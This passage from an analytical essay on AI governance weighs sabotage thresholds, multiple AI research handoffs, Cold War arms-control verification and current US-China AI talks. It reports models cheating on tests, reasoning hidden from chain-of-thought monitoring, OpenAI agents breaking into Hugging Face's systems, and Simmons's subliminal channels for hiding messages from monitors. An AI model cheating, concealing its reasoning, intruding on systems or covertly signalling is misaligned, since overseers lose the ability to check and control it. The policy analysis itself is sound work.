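| 60% risk of extinction | Sabotage if success is above 19% likely | Above 38% |
| 10% risk of extinction | Above 43% | Above 86% |

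Evidence of safety helps, but Y would still be willing to attack at somewhat worse than even odds unless X also makes a believable promise about what happens afterward. Sabotage that only delayed X would be worth less than 0.63, which would raise all four thresholds. A failed attempt that Y could deny would harm Y less than a war, which would lower the thresholds. The calculation leaves out racing, which Y would also compare with sabotage.

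### Several handoffs

X may not be the only developer that hands off. If four developers do, and each handoff has an independent 80% chance of being safe, the chance that all four are safe is about 41%. That is the same as for four parties accepting a tool, but here each developer can add to the danger on its own.

X can do little about this by improving its own work. If X made its handoff perfectly safe, the chance that all four handoffs were safe would rise only to 51%. If all four developers instead raised their individual chances of a safe handoff from 80% to 90%, the combined chance would reach 66%. X might therefore reduce the overall danger more by publishing its alignment methods than by perfecting them in secret, if its rivals used them. Anthropic has released the software from its alignment experiments so other developers can apply it to their models.

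The developers' models cheat at different rates. UA.News reports Gray Swan results in which Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time, both far more than GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures don't measure the safety of a handoff, but they suggest that a developer can't judge the danger of a rival's handoff from its own model's results.

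The 41% figure assumes that one failure is enough for disaster. If the AI systems that stayed sound had a 50% chance of containing each failure, the chance of avoiding disaster would be about 66%. The figure also assumes that the handoffs succeed or fail independently, but developers that use the same methods could all fail for the same reason. In Anthropic's experiment, 98% of the methods Claude proposed for reducing flattery used a single published technique. Shared methods make it more likely that all four handoffs succeed, but if the shared method has a flaw, there may be no sound AI left to contain the failures.

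Competitors can also weaken the evidence that X relies on. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow how their models reason. OpenAI is quite confident that the design does not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might, and called for an industry-wide standard on keeping reasoning readable. If readable reasoning makes a model slower or less capable, X can keep it without falling behind only while its competitors do the same. X would then need some acceptance from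 its rivals just to keep checking its AI's motives.

### Going ahead without consent

The obvious reply is that X can proceed even if Y objects. A restraint tool does nothing at Y's data centers until Y lets it in, whereas a handoff runs entirely on X's computers. X would have to weigh the risk of retaliation, as any state does when it builds a weapon or closes a border, but it could decide to take that risk. On this argument, X would like to have Y's tolerance but can act without it, so it's a mistake to count that tolerance as a form of acceptance.

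X can also make retaliation less likely by protecting its data centers, spreading its work across several sites, and handing off gradually so that no single step justifies an attack. Y may doubt that it would carry out its threats, because striking the territory of a nuclear power could harm Y far more than falling behind in AI. X's AI systems might then keep the other handoffs from causing disaster. If X's handoff had an 80% chance of starting well, and the AI systems then had the 90% chance of managing outside dangers that Redwood Research tentatively suggests, the chance of success would be 72%, compared with 41% for four independent handoffs that each had an 80% chance.

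This reply holds for Y's formal consent, but X's own government is different because it can order X to stop. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners and asked Anthropic to restrict access to two of its models. Those measures concerned who could use the models, and a handoff could happen before any release. Engadget reports that Florida's attorney general has gone further, asking a state court to bar OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. A government that learned of a handoff in time could use similar powers to stop the handoff, or take it over.

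The reply is weaker as a guide to what X should do, because some ways of avoiding retaliation also make retaliation more likely. Secrecy hides the handoff from Y, but if Y finds out anyway, it will have seen no evidence of safety and no promise about the benefits. That puts Y in the top left cell of the table, where it would attack at 19%. Moving quickly gives Y less time to react but also leaves X less time to test. The 72% figure also depends on X's AI systems holding off rivals, and the more they do so by sabotage, the more X's plan involves the conflict it was trying to avoid.

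X could lower the risk without a treaty by showing outsiders some of the evidence, for instance by letting independent evaluators work inside the company. It could also hand off only the research that people can still check, and leave decisions about new models to people. Y would then have less to fear, and X would have less to lose if its AI's motives turned out to be bad. But X would move more slowly because people would have to read the results, and it can accept that delay only for as long as its lead lasts or Y agrees to slow down as well.

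## Whether adversaries have accepted shared instruments before: the arms control record

Whether Y would agree to slow down depends partly on whether both governments could rely on the same measurements. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this problem for decades. Each wanted proof that the other was keeping its promises about nuclear weapons, and that proof often had to come from a machine on the other's territory.

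The host, on whose territory the machine stands, has to be sure that it reveals nothing beyond the agreed answer, and the inspector has to be sure that the host hasn't altered it or fed it false data. The steps that reassure one side tend to undermine the other's confidence. If the host takes the machine apart to look for spying equipment, the inspector can't be sure that the host reassembled it without tampering. But the host can't be sure what is inside if the inspector keeps the machine locked.

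### X-rays at a missile factory

In December 1987, Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, a longer-range missile that looked much like it. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had assembled both and shipped them by rail in closed canisters. An official US history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes the American fear that an SS-20 might leave the plant in an SS-25 canister.

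The treaty therefore allowed up to 30 US inspectors to live at the factory gate. In return, the United States let 30 Soviet inspectors watch a rocket plant at Magna, Utah. Both teams started work in July 1988 with simple tools. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, the Soviet inspectors at Magna used a tape measure and a fixed rod to check whether cargo was as big as a banned missile stage.

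At Votkinsk, the Americans could also pick eight canisters a year and have them opened. If the plant shipped, say, 60 canisters a year and six of them held SS-20s, eight random openings would find at least one about 59% of the time. If only one canister held an SS-20, the chance would be 13%. The United States wanted to check every missile, so it planned to install CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar.

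American companies built CargoScan, and it began work 27 months after the treaty was signed. Inspectors with tape measures carried out the treaty for most of its first two years. The United States did sign with the intention of using CargoScan, so the right to install it may have mattered. In the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them*, Tim Fist of the think tank IFP describes CargoScan as a joint US-Soviet development that made the treaty possible. The record doesn't support the claim of joint development and only partly supports the claim that CargoScan made the treaty possible.

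The machine could have imaged far more of a missile than the treaty required, so the two governments spent much of 1989 writing rules to prevent this and signed them that December. The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (Federation of American Scientists copy) limited the Americans to imaging the missile's second stage, whose size distinguished an SS-25 from an SS-20. The agreed image left out a band 139 centimeters wide along the middle of that stage, so they could see only its upper and lower edges.

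Soviet staff enforced these limits themselves. They put markers on the railcar to show where the beam should start and stop, and they could shield the rest of the missile. They also attached radiation detectors to the railcar to check whether X-rays had strayed outside the agreed zone. If an image showed too much, the Americans had to erase it in front of the Soviet staff and start again. The Americans supplied and operated the machine and could calibrate it every day. If it broke down because of something the Soviet side had done, the missile had to stay until the machine was repaired.

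These rules did not prevent a crisis. The Americans declared CargoScan ready in February 1990, but Soviet officials disagreed. Justin Lifflander, an inspector there, recalls in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* that the Soviets worried about how the X-rays would affect the missile's solid fuel and what design details the scans might reveal. When a missile left the factory on March 1, the Soviet side refused to let the Americans scan it. Guards and inspectors watched the railcar together for eight days. On March 9, the Soviet side moved it out unscanned, followed by two more.

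Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without reducing what the machine could do under the rules, according to the Federation of American Scientists' history. The Americans were scanning missiles by the end of the month.

A backup method helped keep the dispute small. Before the first railcar left, the Americans had the canister opened and saw three stages, which meant the missile was an SS-25. The two sides also had a standing commission for such problems and nearly two years of successful inspections behind them. Above all, both governments wanted the treaty to survive. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that Baker's intervention reflected a fear that conservative critics would use the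 dispute against new arms treaties expected to be signed that year.

The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* says the American mission at Votkinsk lasted 13 years. Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* reports that the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under the treaty. But a machine at a factory gate can't detect missiles stored elsewhere. The week before the Votkinsk protest became public, it emerged that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, which the treaty banned. Moscow claimed it had handed them over before the treaty took effect.

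The treaty eventually collapsed over a different missile. The United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile, the 9M729, beyond the permitted range. In December 2018, Russia refused to let US experts inspect it (The Moscow Times, *Russia Says it Won't Let U.S. Inspect Missile*, 2018). Russia displayed the missile's canister the next month, but US officials stayed away and argued that a display couldn't prove how far the missile flew. The United States left the treaty in August 2019. UNIDIR's *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in Arms Control* (2019) concludes from this and other disputes that success often depends less on technology than on whether the parties are still committed to arms control.

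### Measuring explosions

In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify the treaty until 1990, partly because of a dispute over measurement. US scientists estimated the size of Soviet tests from seismic waves, which travel better through the hard rock under the Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk than through the rock under Nevada. Seismologists estimated that this raised the measured magnitude of Soviet tests by about 0.35. Magnitude rises by roughly 0.75 for each tenfold increase in explosive power, so without a correction, a 100-kiloton Soviet test would look like one of about 290 kilotons.

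In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans buried a cable near the Soviet device and timed how quickly the blast crushed it, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Denies It Violates the INF Treaty* (2020) recounts. The main danger for the host was that a cable so close to the device could pick up electrical signals that revealed its design. The two sides later adopted rules that provided for equipment to block such signals. The United States ratified the Threshold Test Ban Treaty about two years after the experiments.

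The delay was partly political. In their study of the negotiations, van der Vink and Paine argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and then called them a fatal flaw in seismic methods. A more accurate instrument won't satisfy someone who doesn't want a treaty, but it can remove one of their arguments, as the joint experiments did.

A complete ban on nuclear testing would have required permanent monitoring, probably with sealed seismic stations on the other side's territory. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on how such a station should send its data. The inspector needed to know that the host hadn't replaced the signal of an explosion with a quiet one, and the host needed to read every message to make sure that the station wasn't also reporting on other things, such as troop movements.

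Older codes can't satisfy both sides, because the same key is used to read and write messages. The host needs the key to check what is leaving its territory, but could also use it to forge data. The inspector could hand over each key after the message was sent, but the host would then be too late to stop a secret from leaving.

The solution was to use a code with separate keys for writing and reading. The sealed station keeps the writing key, and the host gets only the reading key. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) gives an example in which every 48-bit measurement ends with 16 zeros before the station encrypts it. The host can read each message before passing it on. If the host makes up an encrypted message, the chance that it decodes to something ending in 16 zeros is one in 65,536.

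Simmons then found a flaw. The host can confirm that a message contains what it should, but there may be several encrypted versions of the same message. Whoever designed the code could use the choice of version to send hidden information. In the simplest case, one version means 0 and another means 1, and the host reads the same harmless measurement either way. Simmons called this a subliminal channel and showed that detecting it could be as hard as breaking the code.

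Gustavus Simmons seems to have noticed, in a plan for counting missiles, that a monitoring device could secretly leak information. The United States considered moving 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites so that the Soviet Union could never target them all. A sealed box at each site would report whether a missile was there, without revealing which site it was. According to ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the boxes would have contained a Soviet-built encryption unit. Ten hidden bits can identify one site among 1,000, so the unit could have given away every missile's location.

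In Simmons's first version of the channel, each hidden bit removes one bit of protection against forgery. Hiding ten bits in a message with 16 bits of protection would leave six, raising a forger's chance of success from one in 65,536 to one in 64. The inspector would probably accept that in exchange for learning where the missiles were. Simmons later showed that some digital signatures have enough room to hide a message without weakening the protection against forgery.

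The story of the missile plan rests mainly on Simmons's account, written about 20 years later, and a reader of ScienceBlogs doubts that he named the right missile. According to him, experts had already approved the plan when he saw it, the National Security Agency thought the flaw would be easy to prevent in practice, and the United States dropped the plan because of its cost. His mathematical result doesn't depend on the story, and it also applies to AI monitoring. If Y's device signs its reports, X can recompute the contents but not the signature, so the signature could hide a message. X could insist on a method that allows only one valid signature for each report.

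The superpowers discussed placing seismic stations on each other's territory in test-ban talks from 1977 to 1980, which ended without a treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 later created a worldwide network of about 300 stations. Host countries generally run the stations, which sign their data electronically, and all members can see the results. The treaty has never entered into force because several countries, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. The network still operates and has detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests.

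### Cameras over rival territory

Dwight Eisenhower proposed in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other photograph their territory from the air. Soviet leaders dismissed the idea as spying. George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989. NATO and former Warsaw Pact countries signed the Open Skies Treaty in 1992, and it took effect in 2002.

Each country could put cameras on its own aircraft, but only types that every member could buy. The host feared that the cameras would record more than the treaty allowed, and the visitor feared that the host would interfere with the flight. The treaty limited ordinary photographs to a resolution of 30 centimeters, enough to tell a tank from a truck. Experts from other member countries could examine each aircraft and its cameras and watch test flights over patterns painted on the ground. Because doubling a camera's altitude halves the detail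 it records, they could calculate the minimum altitude at which each camera would stay within the limit.

Under the Open Skies Treaty, the host country could search the visitor's aircraft before a flight, put its own people on board, or insist on using its own aircraft. The visitor chose the route, and both countries received the pictures. Members flew more than 1,500 missions. Certification became a political dispute in 2018, when the United States refused to approve new digital cameras on a Russian aircraft, but it changed its mind within weeks. The United States left the treaty in 2020, mainly citing Russian limits on where it could fly, and Russia left the following year.

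### Warheads

The design of a nuclear warhead is much more secret than the length of a missile. An inspector who wants to confirm that a container holds a real warhead has to measure its radiation, which can reveal the design. The host must therefore be certain that the measurement reveals nothing secret, and the inspector, who can't look inside, must be certain that the container doesn't hold a fake.

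From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked in the Trilateral Initiative on a way for the agency to check plutonium from dismantled weapons without learning its shape or exact mass. The proposed instrument would measure the radiation behind an information barrier, electronics that keep the readings inside and show only a result. A green light would mean that the container held weapons-grade plutonium above an agreed mass, and a red light would mean that it did not.

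The difficulty was getting both sides to trust the electronics. A Russian weapons laboratory built one such system with American partners and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended, but no treaty has used it. The initiative's partners had worked out most of a legal agreement, but neither the United States nor Russia put it into force.

The United Kingdom and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played a country with nuclear weapons, the United Kingdom played the inspector, and radioactive cobalt stood in for the plutonium. They later designed an information barrier together, using simple parts, and made several copies so that each side could pick some at random to take apart. This showed that partners can build such a device jointly, but the two countries were allies, and they still considered it unfinished work to prove that a device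 had no hidden functions.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed in *Nature* a way to verify warheads without electronics, by comparing a suspect item with a warhead that the inspector knows to be real. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and makes bubbles in a bank of gel detectors behind it. Dense parts stop more neutrons, so the pattern of bubbles would reveal the design. To prevent this, the host secretly puts bubbles into the detectors beforehand, in the negative of the pattern it expects.

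Suppose the two sides agree on a total of 5,000 bubbles per detector. If the host expects 3,000 neutrons to register at a certain spot, it starts that detector with 2,000 bubbles. Behind a real warhead, every detector ends up near 5,000, and the inspector learns only that the item matches. If a fake lets through 3,500 neutrons at that spot, the detector shows 5,500. Chance usually moves the total by only about 71, the square root of 5,000, so a difference of 500 is obvious.

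The host could try to cheat by adjusting the detectors to suit a fake. To guard against this, the host has to prepare two sets that it claims are identical, and the inspector randomly chooses which goes behind the real warhead and which behind the suspect item. A host that adjusted one set has a 50% chance of being caught each time. After ten rounds, its chance of going undetected is one in 1,024.

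The 2014 paper relied on computer simulations. Researchers from the same group tested the idea in 2016 on arrangements of metal cubes. No government has adopted it. The method requires a warhead that the inspector knows to be real, which the host would have to provide without substituting a fake.

The INF inspectors had solved a simpler version of that problem. To tell SS-20s from SS-25s at Soviet bases, they compared the radiation from closed canisters with measurements of known missiles. According to the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the 1989 rules, the Americans chose two canisters of each type from nine that the Soviet side presented, watched the measurements, and then had one of each type opened. In later inspections, a missile was accepted as an SS-25 if every reading was within 50% of the SS-25 benchmark. A rough comparison was enough because the SS-20 carried three warheads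 and the SS-25 carried one.

These rules also let the Soviet side examine the American detectors, after which the Americans could test them again to make sure they still worked. The detectors then went into tamper-proof containers in a store that neither side could open alone. The Soviet Union let the United States take rough radiation measurements of its warheads, but only after agreeing on exactly where and how.

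Later treaties mostly did not have inspectors look inside warheads. They limited missiles, bombers and launchers, which are much easier to count. Under New START, which expired in February 2026, inspectors could use a neutron detector to confirm that an object was *not* a warhead, a check that reveals no warhead design.

### Neutral suppliers and shared processors

Rivals who can't trust each other's equipment might look for a supplier in a neutral country. For decades, Crypto AG, a Swiss company, sold encryption machines to more than 100 governments. In 2020, the *Washington Post*, the German broadcaster ZDF and the Swiss broadcaster SRF revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and weakened many of its machines so that they could read customers' messages. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry found that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993.

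The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, reportedly because they suspected the company's Western connections. Many countries trusted the neutral label, but the two with the most reason to be suspicious did not. Y's government would probably react the same way to a monitoring device from a neutral supplier. A neutral site could still help if both sides also inspected the equipment. Harack and colleagues propose a data center that the parties verify for themselves, so they wouldn't have to rely on the host's reputation.

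As far as the public record shows, Washington and Moscow never agreed on a processor that both could trust to handle warhead secrets under a treaty, though writers on AI verification often make the broader claim that they never agreed on any trusted processor. The Russian system demonstrated in 2009 came closest. The INF rules also allowed each side to install devices to protect its data from tampering, but only after both had agreed on how the devices would work.

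However, the Soviet Union accepted American computers at the gate of Votkinsk, one of its most secret factories, and the INF rules listed them by maker and model. It agreed to this because the computers could record only what passed through the gate, and because it had a say in what the cameras and X-rays could show. The failure to agree on a shared processor doesn't prove that distrust made one impossible. No treaty in force required warhead measurements, so neither government had much reason to finish the work.

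### What the successes shared

| Instrument | What it measured | Who supplied it | How long it took | Did rivals rely on it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray machine at Votkinsk | Size of a missile's second stage | United States | 27 months from signing the treaty to routine use | Yes |
| Cables at test sites | Power of an explosion | The visiting side | 16 years from signing to ratification, two of them after the joint experiments | Yes |
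| Open Skies cameras | Objects on the ground, at 30 cm resolution | Usually the visiting side | 13 years from the 1989 proposal to entry into force | Yes, until 2020–21 |
| Trilateral Initiative's barrier | Whether a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium | Russian laboratory with US partners | 13 years to a demonstration | No |
| UK–Norway barrier | Radiation from a warhead stand-in | Both together | Several years to a prototype | Not built by rivals |
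| Zero-knowledge comparison | Whether two objects match | Academic researchers | Two years from proposal to laboratory test | No |

Shared instruments worked in arms control when they measured something narrow and physical, and the host could control or check what they recorded. Neither side had to trust the other's electronics with its most valuable secrets. This record favors network taps and chip counts for AI, which also measure narrow things. Judging a developer's safety case is closer to inspecting a warhead, because the evidence contains the secrets. Arms control negotiators never solved that problem in a treaty, and mostly limited things that were easier to count.

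The successful cases also had a tolerable backup when the instrument was late or in dispute. At Votkinsk, inspectors could open a canister and see the outside of a missile without learning how to build one. The backup for a disputed tap would probably be an inspector reading X's records, which could give away X's methods. Delay also did less harm. The three missiles that left Votkinsk without a scan in March 1990 did not change the balance of power, but a month of unmonitored training at Y's data centers might change it if the two sides were close.

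Harack and colleagues argue that better ways of checking missiles widened the political options at the end of the Cold War and eventually made the INF Treaty possible. But much of the work at Votkinsk came after the signing. According to the Federation of American Scientists history, Soviet officials had to approve the technical documents, engineers had to put up the buildings, and the two sides had to negotiate the rules for using the machine. X and Y would probably also have to sign an agreement first, rely on cruder checks such as counting chips, and add better instruments as they became ready.

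## What rival companies and governments have accepted and refused since 2025

Governments and AI companies have had many chances since 2025 to accept or refuse checks on AI. None of the proposals would have bound rivals the way a tool for restraining AI development does, but the responses show what each party was willing to reveal, and to whom. The earliest dispute was over chips, where the United States could try to impose a check without China's agreement.

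### Location checks on exported chips

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to find out where exported chips end up. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the permitted methods: facility inspections, company statements, and signals from the chips.

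The chip's location signal is the hardest method to evade and needs the least cooperation from China. Inspectors need permission to enter a Chinese data center, and a company's statement is reliable only if the company is honest, but the chip reports its position whether or not its owner consents. For the same reason, the signal looks the most like a back door, a hidden way for outsiders to get into a device or control it.

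China's government reacted to American proposals for tracking features in chips before Congress had passed any of them. At the end of July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain possible back doors in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay within US export limits, and the US government had just agreed to let sales to China resume. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and American experts' claims that Nvidia could already locate its chips and shut them down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips have no back doors that would let anyone control them remotely. Its chief security officer then argued publicly that no chip should have a kill switch, because hackers would exploit it.

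Sales did not recover. By mid-August, Beijing was reportedly urging companies to avoid the H20. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took this as a sign that Chinese officials feared Nvidia's chips would become the standard in China, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia, AMD China revenue deal could be model for others, says Bessent* (2025). In December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he was uncertain whether China would accept the more powerful H200 even if the United States allowed its export, according to Pakistan Today's *Chinese vice premier holds call with US treasury secretary, trade representative* (2025).

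The US government licensed the H200, but *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the licensed chips still weren't selling. In November, Bessent described "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who he said were trying to build their own chips (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). Nvidia has since stopped selling the licensed H200 (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). It still made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region in the three months to October, so China had not shut the company out entirely.

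Location checks gained support in Washington. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. In November, attention turned to Nvidia's ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under criminal investigation in the United States for suspected chip smuggling. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defense bill, which Congress had not yet passed.

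The act would let the US government find diverted chips but not disable them. Foster plans to go further next year. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), his next proposal would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting. Somebody could then stop a chip by withdrawing its license. The Chinese regulator raised that fear in 2025, when Nvidia could truthfully answer that its chips had no such feature.

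### What the dispute shows about a tool from one side

The Chinese regulator published no evidence of a back door, and it did not need any to raise suspicion, because a finished chip is too complex for a buyer to examine fully. Nvidia's denial could reassure China only as far as China trusted Nvidia and the government that regulates it. If one government supplied a monitoring device for a rival's data centers, the rival's officials could raise the same suspicion without evidence, and the supplier could not disprove it.

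The United States treats Chinese equipment much the same way. In 2022, its communications regulator stopped approving new Huawei and ZTE equipment on national security grounds. X's government would probably be no more willing than Y's to install the other side's hardware.

The H20 case may be weak evidence of distrust, however. Beijing wants a domestic chip industry, and discouraging purchases from Nvidia helps Chinese chip makers whether or not the H20 is safe. Bessent's explanations in 2025 and 2026 both rest on this motive. The accusation also came during a trade dispute in which each side sought leverage. If Beijing's real reason was to protect domestic industry, proof that the chip had no back doors would not have changed the outcome.

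Chinese companies also seem less worried than their government about depending on foreign hardware. Some rent time on restricted chips in overseas data centers, where the owner could cut them off at any moment. They would presumably not do this if they found such dependence intolerable. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access too, which makes the Chinese government's warning about dependence look more reasonable.

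Most importantly, China would have gained nothing from location checks except the chips. Beijing would have learned nothing about American data centers, and the United States would have accepted no limit. The dispute is good evidence that a rival will resist a device that one side designs, supplies and benefits from. It is much weaker evidence that a rival would resist a device that works the same way in both countries, or network taps whose sensitive parts each side builds for itself.

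Chip controls may also affect the chances of a broader deal. Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA Group quoted in Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*, argues that a US strategy of blaming Chinese progress on loopholes and theft will make technical safety talks harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests loosening the controls in exchange for an AI safety pact. Such a trade would be a side payment, but Congress is moving toward tighter controls.

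### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have had more success talking about AI than trading chips, but their May 2024 meeting in Geneva went badly. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted toward politics and trade.

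The United States and China tried again in 2026. After President Trump visited Beijing in May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced it when Geopolitechs published *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The two countries had held their first exchange by the time Xi came to Washington in September, according to Roytburg (2026), *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

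The September summit produced the first written commitments. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the United States and China established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, with another exchange by November ("Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI). They also agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents. China's statement included a principle that AI must stay under human control.

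Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because the United States led by at least a year (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He objected to exposure as well as delay, as the leader in the earlier example would. Bessent said, "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause" (NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*).

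In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include exchanges of good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He said the two sides had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. He added that Americans "should harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he didn't say whether the channel was working.

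Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new US limits on remote chip access. China's foreign and commerce ministries had objected to the limits, but the meeting was still warm. Tighter chip controls evidently don't always stop the two governments from talking, though they may limit what the talks achieve. The Chinese account of the meeting promised closer cooperation on AI (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Trump said that he and Xi both thought minimal safeguards would be good, but when asked what these would be, he said they hadn't discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*).

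The next day in Washington, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Bessent later told CNBC the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA found no mention of this agreement in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

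The table separates the written record from what officials announced.

| Meeting in 2026 | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | No signed agreement on AI | A government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | The dialogue, a further exchange by November, an incident channel, and China's statement on human control | Possible talks on runaway AI agents and on terrorists' access to cyber and biological weapons |
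| Shenzhen, November | China's promise of closer cooperation on AI | "Joint guardrails" and human involvement in military decisions |

Nothing in either column includes verification. According to War on the Rocks (2026), the September agreement has no means of verification or enforcement and would not slow AI development in either country. The incident channel depends on each government's willingness to report its own failures. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that nobody has said which incidents would qualify. One candidate is from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If Y's government never used the channel, X's government couldn't tell whether Y had avoided such accidents or concealed them.

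Beijing has also said less than Washington about what it wants. Tsinghua CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University, notes that China has not published a clear agenda for the dialogue, which leaves the United States to propose many of the topics. A foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an "important pathway" and asked for the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026)). Those remarks don't show whether China would admit inspectors.

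### Evaluators inside the companies

AI companies have accepted more intrusive checks than governments have, but only from people the companies choose. In July 2026, AI company employees called for tools to slow AI development in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. The letter did not commit their employers to anything, and a company that opposes a slowdown today can still support having the option of one later.

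In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further, calling for slower development and promising to let independent evaluators work inside his company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. Outside evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. They also provide little information about a company's internal use of its models or the monitors it relies on.

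The promise gives evaluators a job like that of a shared inspector. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. Instead, the evaluators see the information and publish their conclusions. But the company selected the evaluators, and no competitor takes part.

Even so, the companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, an October Reuters report carried by The Indian Express, describes negotiations in which both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. A person who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators said that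 the information a company considers secret can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

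These worries arose among American companies and evaluators, who share a legal system and can sue one another. The worries would be much stronger if the evaluator came from a rival country. The proposed ban on working at two companies at once would also complicate an agreement between X and Y, which would want the same inspectors to examine both so that each could be sure the other faced the same standard.

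Anthropic has started to carry out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture is a less independent choice because it already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which pays it directly for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

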